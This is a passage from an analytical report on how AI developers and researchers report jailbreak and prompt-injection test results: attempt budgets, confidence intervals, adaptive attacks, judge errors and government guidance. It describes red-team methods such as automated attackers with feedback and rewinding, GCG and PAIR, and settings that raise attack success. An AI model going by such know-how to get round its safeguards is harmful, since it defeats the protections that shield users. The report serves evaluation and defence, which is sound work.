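Some of the most important claims in system cards do not include a rate. Anthropic states that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Opus 5. Such a jailbreak is a way round the safeguards that is easy to discover and turn into an attack, works on many tasks, and gives attackers substantial new abilities. Anthropic reports the same finding for two later releases in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

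The Opus 5 card describes how testers attacked the model's cyber safeguards, which makes its negative result far more informative than a bare statement would be. One outside firm spent about 100 hours and completed one of the test tasks, using prompts specific to that task. Another spent around 16 hours and completed none. Gray Swan's automated attacker failed with 150 attempts per task. Anthropic's automated attacker could make up to 400 calls to the model, received feedback when the safeguards blocked it, and could return to an earlier point in the conversation.

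They also show its limits. The firm's success on one task did not count as a critical jailbreak because the method was unlikely to work on other tasks. That distinction doesn't matter to an attacker who only wants that one task done. And 116 hours is little compared with the time thousands of users can spend in the first week after a release. Partly for this reason, Anthropic runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders for successful attacks, but the prompt injection bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up when the card came out.

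Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one model with two levels of safeguards, and ran its standard harmful-request tests on Mythos 5.1, the more permissive version. Those results may overstate the risk for Fable 5.1, the version most people can use. Testing the more permissive version is cautious, as long as readers don't assume the results describe Fable 5.1.

### Disclosure and incentives

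A company that publishes results for more settings gives journalists more numbers to choose from. When Anthropic released the results for Opus 4.8, VentureBeat led with a browser agent that attackers hijacked 31% of the time before safeguards engaged. The same article acknowledged that Anthropic's system card broke down prompt injection results by type of agent, which others did not. About two months later, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* led with the finding of zero successful attacks in auto mode. Both figures were real results from the same kind of table, but VentureBeat's came from the least protected setting and The Decoder's from the most protected.

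A company that published a single rate from one attempt would have avoided the first headline. A hurried buyer might also compare xAI's 0.01 for jailbreaks with Anthropic's 78.6% for computer use and conclude that Grok was the safer model, though xAI's figure comes from a short test of refusals and Anthropic's from a test that gives an adaptive attacker 200 tries. If buyers often make this mistake, companies that test thoroughly will be at a commercial disadvantage because those that test less will look better.

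On a less charitable reading, detailed tables still leave a company plenty of room to present itself well. Anthropic decides when to retire a benchmark, which rivals to test and how, and which comparison to put in the text. Its summary for Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test, and also that it refused malicious requests as an agent at the lowest rate of the models evaluated. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the launch post that many more people will read, calls the model "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection".

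Developers also choose when to publish safety reports. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without one, which critics considered a breach of commitments it had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google DeepMind's later *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that it contains more essential information than earlier cards.

Both readings seem right, but they aren't equally strong arguments against disclosure. Outsiders can see most of the weaknesses in Anthropic's comparisons only because it published the number of scenarios, the source of the attacks and the results without safeguards. A single published rate may hide the same problems or worse ones, and outsiders can't check. Developers would have less reason to withhold details if they all had to report the same attempt budgets and settings, because a company couldn't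 improve its headline result by leaving them out.

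## Surveys of reporting practice and the proposed standards

Evaluators inside and outside companies have no common format for reporting attempt budgets and settings. Surveys from 2026 counted which details usually accompany a published score and which are missing. Government bodies produced guidance on evaluations the same year, but most of it covers fixed benchmarks rather than attacks.

### Uncertainty in 210 safety benchmarks

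*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks. In 166 of them (79%), the main or only result is a proportion of pass/fail outcomes. Most (89%) use fixed test data, and 68% test only single question-and-answer exchanges. Only 34% include a statement of which risks they leave out.

Nearly all the benchmarks (94%) acknowledge uncertainty, but most do so with a disclaimer, and a typical benchmark gives a single figure without a confidence interval. Readers can't tell from a warning that models are sensitive to wording whether a difference of three percentage points between two models is meaningful. Bean and colleagues similarly found, in a wider review of 445 benchmark articles, that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The two reviews cover different benchmarks, so their percentages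 aren't directly comparable, but both suggest that researchers mention uncertainty much more often than they measure it. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative because one author coded the benchmarks and another reviewed the codes.

Yu and colleagues also offer a 37-item checklist for benchmark designers. Its items on uncertainty include confidence intervals and the variation in scores across random seeds, rewordings and versions of the judge. Those on configuration include the date of access, temperature, top-p value and system prompt. They applied the checklist to AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, which fully met seven items, partly met 15 and missed 15. AIR 2024's designers had checked their judge against human labels but published refusal rates without confidence intervals.

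No checklist item covers the attempt budget, so in the example with 100 requests, a tester could follow all 37 items and publish a one-shot ASR of about 1% with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0% to 5.4%. That interval covers only single attempts, and the ASR@100 of 7.1% lies outside it.

### Greedy decoding and unequal attempt budgets

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examine research on attacks and defences, where attempt budgets matter most. They report that greedy decoding is the most common way to draw answers from the model under attack. They say this gives overoptimistic results because deployed products usually sample, and they recommend judging several answers to each prompt under realistic settings. Tim Beyer also led the sampling experiments that compared better prompts with more samples.

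They also want researchers to distinguish clearly between attacks that test a single refined prompt and attacks that repeat attempts until one works. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at the same budget or at the same success rate, and reading the flagged answers by hand where possible.

Seemingly minor technical choices can also change the result. Beyer and colleagues ran the GCG attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable software setups. The attack succeeded on 77% of requests with Meta's own chat template (the format that marks who is speaking), 85% with another widely used template, and 71% when they stored the model's weights at lower precision. Without a system message, the rate fell to 47%. A report that gives only the model's name and the temperature would omit all of these differences.

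Evaluations often use too few prompts to settle a comparison. Common data sets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and researchers sometimes use as few as 40 of them. With 150 prompts and a success rate of 50%, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, and this does not account for randomness in the answers.

Selective reporting can understate or overstate a model's safety. According to Beyer and colleagues, papers typically report an attack at the budget where its success rate is highest, without showing how the rate varies with the budget. This makes the attacked model look weak. Researchers presenting a new defence instead have an incentive to make the defended model look strong.

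Without a common attempt budget, results from different papers can't simply be pooled. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies on benchmarks and safety, published between 2018 and 2026. They did not calculate a combined effect, and they avoided comparing numbers across papers when the protocols measured different things. They also did not treat a high attack success rate as stronger evidence if the attempt budget or judge was unclear. In their research agenda, they call for reporting results at attempt budgets fixed in advance. Beyer and colleagues require equal budgets only within a comparison, so two papers could each follow their advice and still publish rates that aren't comparable with each other.

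### Settings missing from 100,000 results

The largest count of missing information comes from *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which checked whether about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks came with the information needed to run each test again. For an ordinary test, it required only the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. For a test of an agent, it also required the test software, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. It did not require seeds or hardware details for either.

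Even so, 96.5% of the results lacked at least one of these items, and 93.9% lacked the temperature. For agents, the plan and the limits were always missing, so a reader could not tell how long any agent had been allowed to run. In 180 cases where a developer and an outside tester both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers supplied none of the basic settings, while the outside testers supplied 16.6% of them.

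These figures come from structured records, so a setting that a developer mentioned only in the text of a system card may count as missing. Most of the benchmarks also appear to measure capability rather than safety. The finding is therefore weak evidence about any particular system card, but it does show how much context leaderboards leave out when they list a score.

Independent checks are also rare, since 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than the 5% threshold they had set. That threshold ignores sampling error, so some of the disagreements may be due to chance. Because the settings are missing, readers usually can't tell whether a gap comes from chance, a different prompt or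 a different temperature.

The three sets of recommendations overlap less than one might expect:

| | Yu and colleagues, checklist | Beyer and colleagues, recommendations | Reuel and colleagues, minimum for re-running a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Variation across random seeds | Several answers per prompt | Not included |
| Attempt budget | Not included | Equal budgets, or equal success rates | Limits on the run, for agents only |
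| Configuration | Decoding settings, system prompt, date of access | Chat template, numerical precision and similar details | Temperature, answer length, and test software for agents |
| Adaptive attacks | A description of how testers look for new risks | Discussed, but not in the final list | Not included |
| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals, standard errors or worst-case bounds | Confidence intervals | Not included |

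### Guidance from governments

In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published an initial public draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models, and took comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three groups of practices: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and advises evaluators to qualify their claims. Adoption is voluntary, so companies that publish more than their competitors would still be at a commercial disadvantage.

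The introduction to NIST's draft, quoted in a comment from Princeton University, focuses on capabilities but states that many of the practices also apply to properties such as robustness. The commenters want NIST to make reliability an evaluation objective in its own right, because accuracy alone is not enough. This would matter for safety too, because an average failure rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time.

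A separate statistical report from NIST, AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider population of questions the benchmark is meant to represent. It explains that asking each question more times makes the estimates more precise, but can't remove the uncertainty from having a limited number of questions.

The example with 100 requests shows how large this second kind of uncertainty can be. Suppose the requests are a random sample from a larger population. If the tester tries $n$ requests $m$ times each, the variance of the average success rate is

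$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}\right),$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the success probability between requests, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance of a single attempt at one request. Here these are about 0.0049 and 0.0058. With one attempt per request, the standard error is 1.03 percentage points. A hundred attempts per request reduce it only to 0.70. Spending the same 10,000 attempts on 10,000 different requests would reduce it to 0.10, but would give no direct evidence about ASR@100. A tester who wants both the average and the effect of persistence has to divide the budget between new requests and repeated ones.

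AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first best-practice document from NAAIMES, an international network of government institutes whose members include the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union. The document (NAAIMES, 2026) excludes red-team testing, tests of agents and the interpretation of results. It says that many of its practices still apply to agents, and refers readers to AI 800-2 and other documents for the rest.

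Both documents deal with tests whose questions don't change in response to the model. That is a reasonable place to start, since testers can agree on rules for a fixed benchmark more easily than for a creative opponent. But neither document is mainly about adaptive attacks, which raised some published success rates from near zero to over 90%. NIST's center said in January that it expected to produce guidelines for further types of evaluation. Its next draft, announced in November in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), concerns uplift, the help a model gives people beyond what they could already do.

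### A report that fits on one page

None of these proposals alone would show the full range of results in the 100-request example, but a ten-line table could. Suppose the tester makes 100 attempts at each request and the results match the expected values as closely as whole numbers allow. The original example had no second configuration, adaptive attack or imperfect judge, so those entries are invented.

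| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | A member of the public with a chat account, who sees only the replies and gets up to 100 attempts per request |
| Configuration | Exact model version and date, temperature 1.0, the product's system prompt and safeguards, reasoning on |
| Fixed requests, one-shot ASR | 1.1% (0.0% to 5.4%) |
| Fixed requests, ASR@10 | 2.8% (0.6% to 8.5%) |
| Fixed requests, ASR@100 | 7% (2.9% to 13.9%) |
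| The same with reasoning off, ASR@100 | 12% (6.4% to 20.0%) |
| Adaptive attack, ASR@100 | 24% (16.0% to 33.6%) |
| Judge's false flags | People read all 150 flagged answers and confirmed 108 |
| Judge's misses | People read 500 random unflagged answers and found none harmful |
| Record per request | Two requests had 52 and 48 successes, five had one or two, and 93 had none |

The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, calculated by treating each request as one trial and rounding the number of requests broken to a whole number. This makes the first two intervals somewhat wider than necessary. The calculation also assumes that the requests are a random sample of the ones that matter. If they came from a few templates, the intervals should be wider.

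A tester who made one greedy pass could have reported 0% for the same model. In the table, persistence raises the result from 1.1% to 7%, a setting that any user can change raises it to 12%, and an adaptive attacker raises it to 24%. Readers can pick the row that fits their situation, and a developer can't make the model look safer by choosing a different row for the headline.

Checking the judge's verdicts can change the reported result substantially. The judge wrongly flagged 42 of the 9,892 harmless answers (0.4%). If those errors had fallen at random on the 93 unbroken requests, they would have made about 32 of them look broken, and the uncorrected ASR@100 would have been about 39% instead of 7%. The check for misses is less conclusive. The tester found no harmful answers among the 500 checked, but there could still be about 59 among the 9,850 that the judge did not flag, so the true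 ASR@100 could be well above 7%. A more careful tester would read more of the unflagged answers.

The per-request record is the most useful line for an engineer because it shows that two requests account for 100 of the 108 successes. Fixing only those two would lower the one-shot ASR from 1.1% to 0.08%, which looks like a near-complete repair, but would lower ASR@100 only from 7% to 5%. Outsiders can also use the record to calculate ASR@N for any budget up to 100, so the tester doesn't have to guess which budgets readers will want.

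For a test of a defence, the table also needs a row for the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, because a model that refused everything would get zeros in all the other rows. Beyer and colleagues found that few papers on defences report this share properly, although measuring it takes little compute because each harmless request needs only one answer.

### The cost of repeated and adaptive tests

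Cost is a prominent counterargument in the position paper by Beyer and colleagues. Large tests are expensive, and stricter requirements would make this research harder for university groups. A small study can be enough when the effect is large. For example, an attack that succeeds on 48 of 50 requests shows that the model is vulnerable, even if the exact rate is uncertain.

However, repeated sampling takes less compute than the attacks. By their count, the GCG attack needs 256,000 forward passes (one calculation through the whole model) for each request, and the PAIR attack needs 60,000. An answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes, so a hundred answers take about 50,000. These counts are rough because some passes take more compute than others. Still, a researcher with enough compute to run either attack can usually also repeat the plain request a hundred times.

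The one-page report would need about 30,000 answers: 10,000 for each of the two settings and up to 10,000 for the adaptive attack. At 500 tokens per answer and an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the 15 million tokens would cost $150. Human reading would cost more, because the 650 answers in the two judge checks would take about 22 hours at two minutes each, and the other two tests would need their own checks.

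Repeated attempts are hardest to afford when testing agents. At the median cost of $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra in AISI's simulated network, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $168,000. A tester with less money could attempt every task once or twice and repeat a random subset many times. The subset has to be random because repeating only the tasks that looked vulnerable would overstate the danger for the whole list.

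Beyer and colleagues suggest something similar for benchmarks, with a small standard subset for quick experiments and the full set for headline claims. They acknowledge that researchers may stop running the full set once reviewers accept the subset.

### Whether disclosure helps attackers

A detailed report gives attackers little help, because its table contains no attack and need not contain the requests. The developer can identify the requests by number instead of printing their wording, as long as an outside auditor can see the full list. Attackers can learn from the row for reasoning off which mode is weaker, but anyone with an account can find that out by trying both, and customers need the information to protect themselves. If one setting has a serious weakness, the developer can fix it before publishing.

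Keeping the requests themselves secret can also help prevent overfitting. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the US government. Scale's head of policy said that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so the company holds the data back. However, this means outsiders can't check whether the questions are any good. Regularly publishing old questions and replacing them would reduce that problem, and Beyer and colleagues propose fresh held-out sets as often as every quarter.

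### Ordinary use and the worst case

The 24% in the adaptive row says almost nothing about how often ordinary users will receive a harmful answer. For that purpose, Yu and colleagues multiply the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of requests for sexual content and 84.8% of requests about violence and extremism, which looks like similar performance. But sexual content was about 7.5 times as common in a collection of roughly a million real user queries. The estimated exposure is therefore 1.15% of all queries for sexual content and 0.12% for violence and extremism. (The paper's main table has these two labels the wrong way round, as its appendix and the multiplication show.)

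The method assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses benchmark requests. This assumption may be far off, because much of the sexual content in real conversations is probably milder than the test prompts. The estimate also gives every harmful answer the same weight, and it doesn't capture the risk from a determined attacker, because a few hundred messages would hardly change the totals on a popular service.

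Yu and colleagues also suggest that developers treat benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in deployment and add a safety margin. This fits badly with their own method, which always puts the frequency of harm in deployment below the benchmark failure rate. A benchmark failure rate can understate the risk for an attacker who adapts and greatly overstate it for the average user. Developers should report the two separately, using the adaptive row for the attacker and an estimate weighted by real use for everybody else.

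### Complete forms and poor tests

A complete form doesn't prove that the test was good. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their own completeness score and give no grades or pass marks. A company could run an obsolete attack, enter the result in the adaptive row and publish a 0% success rate that meets every requirement. The disclaimers in the 210 benchmarks suggest that authors will often do only the minimum a form requires.

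One addition that would make this harder is fixing the attempt budgets before testing, as Ulurmak and Kurban recommend. In the earlier example, the model that looked slightly safer at one attempt was less safe at a hundred, so a company that chose the budget after seeing the results could also choose which model appeared safer.

The other is to run the same attack on a model already known to be weak and report that result beside the main one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in effect that weak model in the Gray Swan competition. The company could still choose a reference model that happens to suit its attack, so an outside tester should choose the model and preferably run the comparison too.
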